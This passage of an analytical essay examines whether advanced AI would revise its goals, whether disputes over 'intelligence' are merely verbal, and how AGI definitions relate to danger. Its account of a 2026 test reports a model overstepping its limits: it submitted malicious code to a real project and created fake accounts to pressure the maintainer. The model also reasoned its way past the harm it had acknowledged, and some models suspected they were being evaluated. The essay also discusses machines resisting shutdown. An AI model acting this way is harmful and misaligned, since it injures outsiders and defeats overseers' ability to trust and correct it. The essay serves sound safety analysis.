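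There may also be a position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects. The goal can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but always settles in the same place if the Tall Order is true. Perhaps there are instead a dozen places where it can settle, some good for people and some terrible, and developers have to choose a starting goal that leads to a good one.

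Häggström concludes that the chance that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. He still puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

### Totschnig's argument that understanding changes goals

A year before Müller and Cannon's paper, Totschnig argued in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a general intelligence may well revise its final goal. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous if it can drive without help, but philosophers since Kant have used the word for the ability to decide on one's own goals or principles. Totschnig thinks a machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense, because what an agent wants depends partly on what it knows.

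An agent's knowledge affects what it takes its goal to mean. Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a machine built to make paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people. The machine might then question whether the bent wires it produces are still paperclips. If it decides they aren't, it has a reason not to convert the whole universe into them. Petersen thought an engineer might avoid the question by specifying an exact alloy, shape and size. Totschnig replies that even technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong. An eighteenth-century chemist might have told a machine to collect phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. Once the machine discovered that phlogiston didn't exist, it would have to give up or guess what the chemist would have wanted.

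The pi machine's goal is harder to unsettle in this way, because no discovery in physics will change the digits of pi. The machine could still have to work out whether a digit counts if another computer found it first, or if nobody stores it. But no answer would obviously make it take people's welfare into account. Even the paperclip machine might interpret its goal as requiring paper to clip, and build paper mills and robots to do the clipping. So when the meaning of a goal can change, a machine's behaviour becomes harder to predict, but not necessarily safer.

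Totschnig has another argument, which he considers incontrovertible. A general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. He says we should therefore expect it to change its goal, whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

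This argument overlooks the difference between understanding a practice and feeling bound by it. An atheist can learn exactly which foods a religion forbids, and why, and still eat them. Similarly, a machine could understand the practice of justifying goals without feeling any need to justify its own. And if values come from an agent's own will, the pi machine may examine its will and find that it wants to produce digits of pi.

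*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a reply to Totschnig, gives a less philosophical reason to expect goals to change. An agent that never *knowingly* changes its goal may still change it by mistake, because no agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly. The pi machine might install a faster memory system without foreseeing that it would corrupt the file containing its goal. Real systems also lack the time to find the best action, and may settle for one that is good enough or carries less risk. So the usual proof that an agent will keep its goal strictly applies only to a perfect reasoner.

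But Dennis does not think an agent has to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine that makes paperclips until it judges that there are enough, then picks something else to do that would benefit people. It has one fixed goal, to serve humanity, but most people would probably call it autonomous. She also thinks people might be able to build in values that limit what a machine does, if they can specify those values accurately.

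In a blog post on Totschnig's paper, Segerdahl (2022) says he thinks writers on future AI accept a norm of projecting a human self-image onto it, and disagree mainly about which image is right. By that norm, the paperclip story is wrong because it projects an image of today's machines instead of human general intelligence. Segerdahl asks whether finding the right image is a sensible aim. His doubt also applies to Müller and Cannon, whose best evidence that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals is that people reflect on theirs.

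Totschnig concludes that we need not fear a paperclip machine, but also that we cannot hope to control a superintelligence by giving it the right goal. The second conclusion undermines the reassurance of the first, because a machine that abandons paperclips for an unknown goal might still be dangerous.

### From thinking about a goal to giving it up

Müller, Cannon and Totschnig all conclude that a machine might well change its goal because it can think about it. For this to happen, the machine must at least judge that some other goal is better, and that judgement must affect what it wants. The pi machine could write a brilliant essay on why digits of pi are worthless, perhaps to win a prize and buy more computers. It would give up digits as a result only if it cared whether its goal was worthwhile.

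Most people care whether their goals are worthwhile, which helps explain why reflection sometimes changes them. The man whose parents taught him to count sand would probably also want friends, comfort and some respect from his neighbours, and each of these could give him a reason to stop counting. A machine might have no comparable desires. But a machine trained on a great deal of human writing might also learn to want worthwhile goals. Whether it did would depend on how people built and trained it, so we can't settle the question by defining intelligence.

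Müller discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong under the name VCM, and some of his answers narrow the disagreement. He said that he and Cannon are asking whether the standard argument for existential risk from AI is sound, not denying that the risk exists. He also admitted that "we have no theory of goals here", and that an agent might need some immovable goal to judge anything at all. If so, the result of its reflection depends on that goal. An agent that cared most about having simple goals could reflect for a thousand years and settle on calculating digits of pi.

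Müller asked whether he and Cannon were assuming that a machine's reflection would resemble human moral thinking. In another answer, he said they might be taken to assume that the results of this reflection are not random. That assumption is too weak to help their argument, because results can be predictable and still terrible.

### A model that attacked and called the attack harmful

A test in July 2026 provides a little evidence about the difference between judging an act harmful and refraining from it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, the model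 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed that run without internet access. Models on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done so far. They stopped the run just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

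Once the researchers had added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued with the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces added. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing with it. Mythos 5 mostly stopped only when they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

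This could be an example of moral insight without moral motivation, if the model knew that its attack would harm someone and went ahead anyway. But it may not have reached the same judgement while it was working. It often said that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks.

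If that is what happened, the model resembles a man who sincerely condemns theft but, whenever he needs money, persuades himself that nobody owns the wallet he has found. He avoids having the moral knowledge when it matters, so his behaviour doesn't show that such knowledge fails to motivate. It does show that an agent can give the right answer when asked and still not act on it.

Beyond that, the test shows little about superintelligence. It involved one kind of task, and the researchers replayed a single incident. A model may say that an attack would be harmful without having any moral knowledge. No one knows whether Mythos 5 has a final goal, and nobody asked it to reconsider one. A far more capable system might also be much better at matching its actions to what it says.

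Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. These results might mean that better training can close the gap between judgement and action. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much the models had improved.

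### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon's objection is about the meaning of a word, so one can avoid it by leaving the word out:

1. AI systems may become able to defeat any human attempt to stop them.
2. That ability does not guarantee that their goals are compatible with human survival.

Neither premise depends on whether such systems are generally or instrumentally intelligent. The first premise includes the word "may" because Müller acknowledged on LessWrong that he and Cannon had taken the singularity claim to mean that the machine would *definitely* be out of control, and the argument perhaps doesn't require that certainty.

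Someone who agrees with Müller and Cannon can still reject the second premise by saying that any system able to outmanoeuvre all of humanity would also reflect on its goals and come to value human life. But that is a claim about how such systems behave, and she would need evidence for it or an argument as ambitious as the Tall Order. She could no longer say that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" has two meanings.

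The two premises do not quite establish the danger, though. Strong locks don't guarantee that a house is warm, but the house may have good heating. Similarly, the ability to defeat people might not guarantee safe goals, but developers might have another way of guaranteeing them. The argument therefore needs a third premise:

3. People may build such systems without any other reliable way of making their goals compatible with human survival.

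None of this requires a fixed goal. A harmless goal stays harmless if it is fixed, whereas goals that keep changing unpredictably have many chances to become harmful. If the chance of this is 1 per cent each year, the chance of it happening at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Revision reduces the danger only if something steers it towards good goals. If the yearly chance started at 1 per cent but halved every year as the machine grew wiser, the total would be about 2 per cent. Totschnig and Goertzel both expect unpredictable changes, so their theories give us no reason to feel safe.

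A goal also doesn't need to last long to cause harm. A machine probably can't achieve its current goal if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown for as long as it has that goal. If it can defeat human opposition, a week might be long enough to do irreversible damage.

The system could also be dangerous if it had more than one goal. It might divide its efforts between proving theorems, building telescopes and keeping its hardware running. If its factories made the air unbreathable, they would harm us just as much however sensibly it had balanced those goals. Many systems with different goals could also be dangerous if they competed for land and energy and left too little for people.

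Each premise still needs evidence. The first needs evidence about contests with people who fight back, since a system can excel at mathematics and still lose to someone who controls its electricity. The people won fairly easily in July. UK AISI reports that its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system on the morning of 28 July, and that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and then stopped all related evaluations. More informative evidence would cover how well AI systems do against defenders who have comparable systems of their own, and whether they could keep power stations and chip factories running without human help.

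To test the second premise, researchers would need to find out whether systems that reason better about ethics also behave better, even when nobody has trained them to and they do not suspect a test. It would count against the premise if behaviour reliably improved with understanding across systems built in very different ways. Brilliant people who commit murder are some evidence for the premise, but all people have similar brains, and the link between understanding and behaviour might be stronger or weaker in machines.

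The July test is most relevant to the third premise. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to avoid harming people, and the training affected its answers more than its actions. To show that later models are really safer, researchers will need tests that the models cannot recognise as tests, or a way to identify a model's goals that doesn't depend on what the model says or does while someone is watching.

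## Is the disagreement only about the word?

Leaving out the word "intelligence" removed one objection to the risk argument, and it also works on the wider disagreement about what intelligence is. A *verbal dispute* is a disagreement that disappears once the parties stop using the contested word. The philosopher William James described one about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. People argued over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agreed about where the man and the squirrel were, so separating the two meanings settled the argument.

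### Chalmers's test

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) turned James's approach into a general test. The parties stop using the contested word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a remaining disagreement that, if resolved, would settle at least part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. For example, two detectives who disagree over whether a butler is a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree over whether he poisoned the soup. The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet may be only about the word, since astronomers on both sides may agree about Pluto's size, orbit and surroundings. They may still disagree about how science should use its terms, but that is also a disagreement about the word.

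When people argue about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each side its own version of the word. For example, one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. If we call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, the philosophers might find that they agree about everything, or they might find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a real question.

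Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar advice in 2008. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines asking a group of futurists whether there will be artificial intelligence in thirty years. At least half say yes and congratulate themselves on agreeing, but describing what they expect without using the term might reveal that they expect very different things. In a companion post, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, he asks what goes on in schools once you stop calling it "education". He also warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one. Chalmers's subscripts do introduce new words, but each has a stated meaning, which removes most of that danger.

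The test can fail for very basic words. If a language had no moral word except "good", its speakers could not state a moral disagreement without it, but the disagreement could still be real. The result also depends on who is arguing, because the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers tend to choose their words carefully.

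### Three imagined systems

To apply the test to intelligence, it helps to imagine three systems that differ more sharply than real ones do.

The *planner* has one fixed goal, to move as much grain as possible through the port of Rotterdam. It plans extremely well, but its builders supplied nearly all its knowledge, and it needs thousands of examples to learn anything new.

The *learner* can pick up almost any skill from a few examples. It has no final goal of its own. It does whatever task someone sets it and otherwise does nothing.

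The *drifter* is a large collection of programs that copy, trade with and rewrite one another. Nobody gave it a goal. One year it mostly hoards electricity, the next it composes and sells music, and it is fairly good at both.

| Definition of intelligence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving one's goals | Planner, which moves more grain than anyone thought possible | Drifter, which gets part of the way to each goal before dropping it | Learner, which has no goals of its own to achieve |
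| Learning new skills efficiently | Learner, which needs only a few examples | Drifter, which learns each new activity at a moderate pace | Planner, which learns slowly and got its skill from its builders |
| Self-organisation | Drifter, which keeps itself going and keeps becoming something else | Planner, which protects itself but never changes what it is for | Learner, which does neither unless someone asks |

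Each definition ranks a different system first. The top row uses Legg and Hutter's sentence and takes "goals" to mean the system's own goals. Their formula, which sets tasks through reward, would rank the learner first. This is because the learner would treat a reward as a request, while the planner would ignore any reward that didn't help it move grain.

Suppose three people each favour a different row of the table. If we call the properties intelligence₁, intelligence₂ and intelligence₃, all three people can agree that the planner has the most of the first, the learner the most of the second and the drifter the most of the third. One of them might still insist that only the planner is *really* intelligent. Chalmers would answer that the only facts still in dispute seem to be about how people use the word.

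The disagreement is most clearly about the word in the claim that a paperclip maximiser would not be a general intelligence, only what Goertzel calls a rogue physical process. Bostrom would call the same machine superintelligent. Both can agree that, whatever it is called, it could outwit people, build factories and use up everything within reach. Similarly, in a passage Chalmers quotes from *Moby-Dick*, the narrator Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish even though he knows that it has lungs and warm blood.

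### What people still disagree about without the word

At least three disagreements survive the test:

- whether the planner could do original science
- whether learning tends to change a system's final goals
- whether broad ability and goal formation come together in practice.

AI systems have already made original scientific discoveries while working on aims that people gave them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof that the equations for fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be. People had already posed both problems. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's overview of its tests, describes humans as the only ones capable of "open-ended innovation and discovery". To test that claim, someone would have to replace "open-ended"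 as well, by saying which discoveries a machine could not make.

The planner would have good reason to study storms, crop diseases and the mathematics of scheduling, any of which might require new theories, but much less reason to study the early universe. So the disagreement is partly about how much of science is useful for a single goal. Someone who thinks a fixed goal severely limits an agent should expect many of the discoveries that would help with grain to come from work that seemed irrelevant to grain beforehand. The maze experiments give this some support, but the planner could fund such work because it might eventually help with grain.

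Goertzel expects learning to change a system's goals, because it changes the concepts the system thinks in. He says a concept may shift gradually and then quite suddenly as a system grows. In his OpenCog software, a system can store its reward function among its other ideas, where further thinking can refine it. Goertzel reports no experiments on this, and admits he has not fully spelled out the arguments for some of his conclusions.

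Suppose the planner learns that quinoa isn't a true grain, because it doesn't come from a grass, and stops shipping it. One observer says that the planner's goal has changed, and another says that it now understands the same goal better. This looks like another verbal dispute, this time about "goal", because both observers expect the planner to refuse quinoa and keep shipping wheat. They would disagree about a fact if only one of them expected further learning to make the planner care about the people who eat the grain. Most people who hope that intelligence will make machines kinder need something like that change to happen, and examples like the quinoa case are weak evidence that it will.

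The last disagreement is about whether systems with broad abilities will usually form their own goals too. People have both, but *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that humans are the only general intelligence available for study, so it is hard to tell which human traits any general intelligence would need and which ones people merely happen to have. The paper therefore proposes checking whether each candidate requirement is really necessary. Here, that means asking whether the learner is possible or whether anything that learned that well would have to start wanting things. Even if the learner is possible, companies might seldom build one, because customers may prefer systems that keep working without instructions, though such a system has not necessarily formed a final goal.

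A disagreement about what to admire may also remain. Two people could agree about everything the planner will ever do and still disagree about whether a mind that can question its goals is better than one that can't. No experiment on the planner would settle this dispute, and the test does not show that it is verbal, since "better" may be a basic word that nobody can replace.

### Reasons to prefer one definition

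Chalmers suggests that instead of asking what something is, we ask what purpose we want the concept to serve, and then look for whatever serves it best. He doesn't conclude that all definitions are equally good. People want the concept of "intelligence" to serve several purposes.

One purpose of a definition of intelligence is to guide research. ARC Prize argues that researchers need an "appropriate feedback signal" to make deliberate progress. If they reward skill alone, developers can increase it by using more data and have less reason to make machines learn efficiently. A definition that many laboratories adopt can therefore change what they build.

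A scoring rule can have similar effects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides these abilities into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, working memory and speed. OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. It scored 57 per cent overall, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4.

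*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) puts more emphasis on consistent adequacy across areas, since a severe weakness in one usually impairs a person as a whole. One could reflect this by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them up and dividing by ten. A system that scored 57 per cent in every area would still get 57 per cent, but GPT-5 would get zero because it scored zero on memory. Its developers would have to improve its memory before progress in other areas could raise its overall score, whereas progress in any area raises an ordinary average. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a total can hide a serious weakness, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

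Definitions matter in contracts too. Chalmers mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is only getting contradiction. The two men may disagree only about the word "argument", but its meaning determines whether the customer got what he paid for. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Any company whose contract changes when AGI arrives has a good reason to dispute how the term is defined.

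Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows that the choice of definition can change whether current systems count as AGI. The paper takes the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human psychological tests or on learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. ARC-AGI scores have risen so much since then that definitions based on learning efficiency might now give a different result.

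The word "intelligence" also expresses approval. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Aristotle argued that people with superior reason should rule and that those without it were slaves by nature. European colonial powers later used claims of superior intellect to justify taking other people's land. During the First World War, psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results to rank races but later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

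Cave thinks this history helps explain why people fear superintelligence. If the cleverest are entitled to rule, a machine cleverer than anyone would be entitled to rule us. He adds that the people who worry most loudly about this are often affluent white men, who have the most to lose because their supposed intelligence has long been used to justify their position. That may well explain some of the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

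The history seems more useful as a warning about trust. If people call the planner "intelligent", they may assume it is also wise and let it run the city as well as the port. Its skill at moving grain doesn't suggest that it would run the city well, or even that it would aim to keep the city fed. Cave proposes only paying attention to the values that come with the word, not giving it up.

### Whether intelligence is a real cluster

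One definition can also be better than another because it groups things that have many properties in common. If you learn that an animal is a mammal, you can predict that it has lungs, warm blood and milk for its young, which is much more than you could predict from knowing only that it lives in the sea and has fins. Linnaeus's classification of the whale was therefore more useful to biologists than Ishmael's, even if the two men could have agreed about every fact.

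Human mental abilities form a cluster of this kind. People who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists represent this tendency with a general factor called *g*. The psychological theory that Hendrycks and colleagues use places *g* above broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, which cover many narrower ones.

Machines fit this pattern less well. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but no ability to store new memories, a combination hardly any person would have. However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which AI systems' abilities were highly correlated with the amount of computing used in their initial training. So machines' abilities may also cluster, but in a different way from ours.

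*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition centred on humans cannot claim to be general, and emphasises adaptability instead. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their ten faculties on human psychology, but accept that some of these may not matter for machines and that machines may have others that people lack. The two papers have somewhat different aims. Burnell and colleagues want to know how close machines are to matching people, and the obvious way to find out is to measure machines against human abilities, even if those abilities are a flawed standard for all possible minds.

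If goal formation usually accompanied the other abilities, that would be a good reason to include it in a definition. But whether it does is the same question about capability and goal formation as before, and researchers have to answer it by studying machines. Including goal formation in the definition beforehand would only lead them to overlook any machines that have capability without goal formation, or the reverse.

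### Definitions of AGI without autonomy

Early users of the term "AGI" did expect it to have some autonomy. Burnell and colleagues report that Shane Legg suggested the term in 2001 for a book Goertzel was preparing. The book described AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could also solve, and learn to solve, many kinds of problem.

Several recent definitions keep only the second half. *What General Intelligence Requires* combines Legg and Hutter's definition with Chollet's to define general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks.

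Hendrycks and colleagues separate ability from autonomy most explicitly. Their ten areas include planning towards a specific goal and working out unstated rules from feedback, but not forming a goal. They separately define *self-sustaining AI* as AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. Omohundro, who expected almost any capable system to acquire resources and resist being switched off, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

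Under this scheme, a version of the learner with enough knowledge and speed could be AGI without wanting anything. The planner might be self-sustaining AI but not AGI, because it learns too slowly. We can't infer from either classification whether such systems are likely. These definitions let us describe capable systems that lack goals of their own, but they mostly just omit autonomy, with no argument that general intelligence is possible without it.

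### Why a definition does not settle the danger

Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its *propensities*, or what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks and how well it fits with human values. Their framework measures only abilities, so two copies of the learner would have identical profiles even if one worked for a hospital and the other for someone planning a massacre. They say researchers need to study propensities separately before deciding whether to deploy a system.

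A low score doesn't guarantee safety either. Hendrycks and colleagues define *cyberwarfare AI* as AI that can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids, banks and other essential systems, and *pandemic AI* as AI that can engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Both could arrive before AGI. A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation would fall well short of AGI, but it might still be able to shut down a country's electricity.

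A definition can be very useful to researchers without showing how dangerous a machine is. Legally classifying a substance as a food or a medicine affects who may sell it and how companies must test it, but not the lethal dose. Aguilera Briones likewise accepts that researchers can study the behaviour and risks of AI systems without settling what counts as AGI.

A definition can still affect the danger indirectly, if people attach rules to it. Suppose a law required strict security only for AGI and used the ten-area definition. A company with a cyberwarfare AI that scored 60 per cent could lawfully leave it on a poorly protected computer. The law would work better if it named the abilities that worried lawmakers, such as attacking power grids, and required security for any system that had them.
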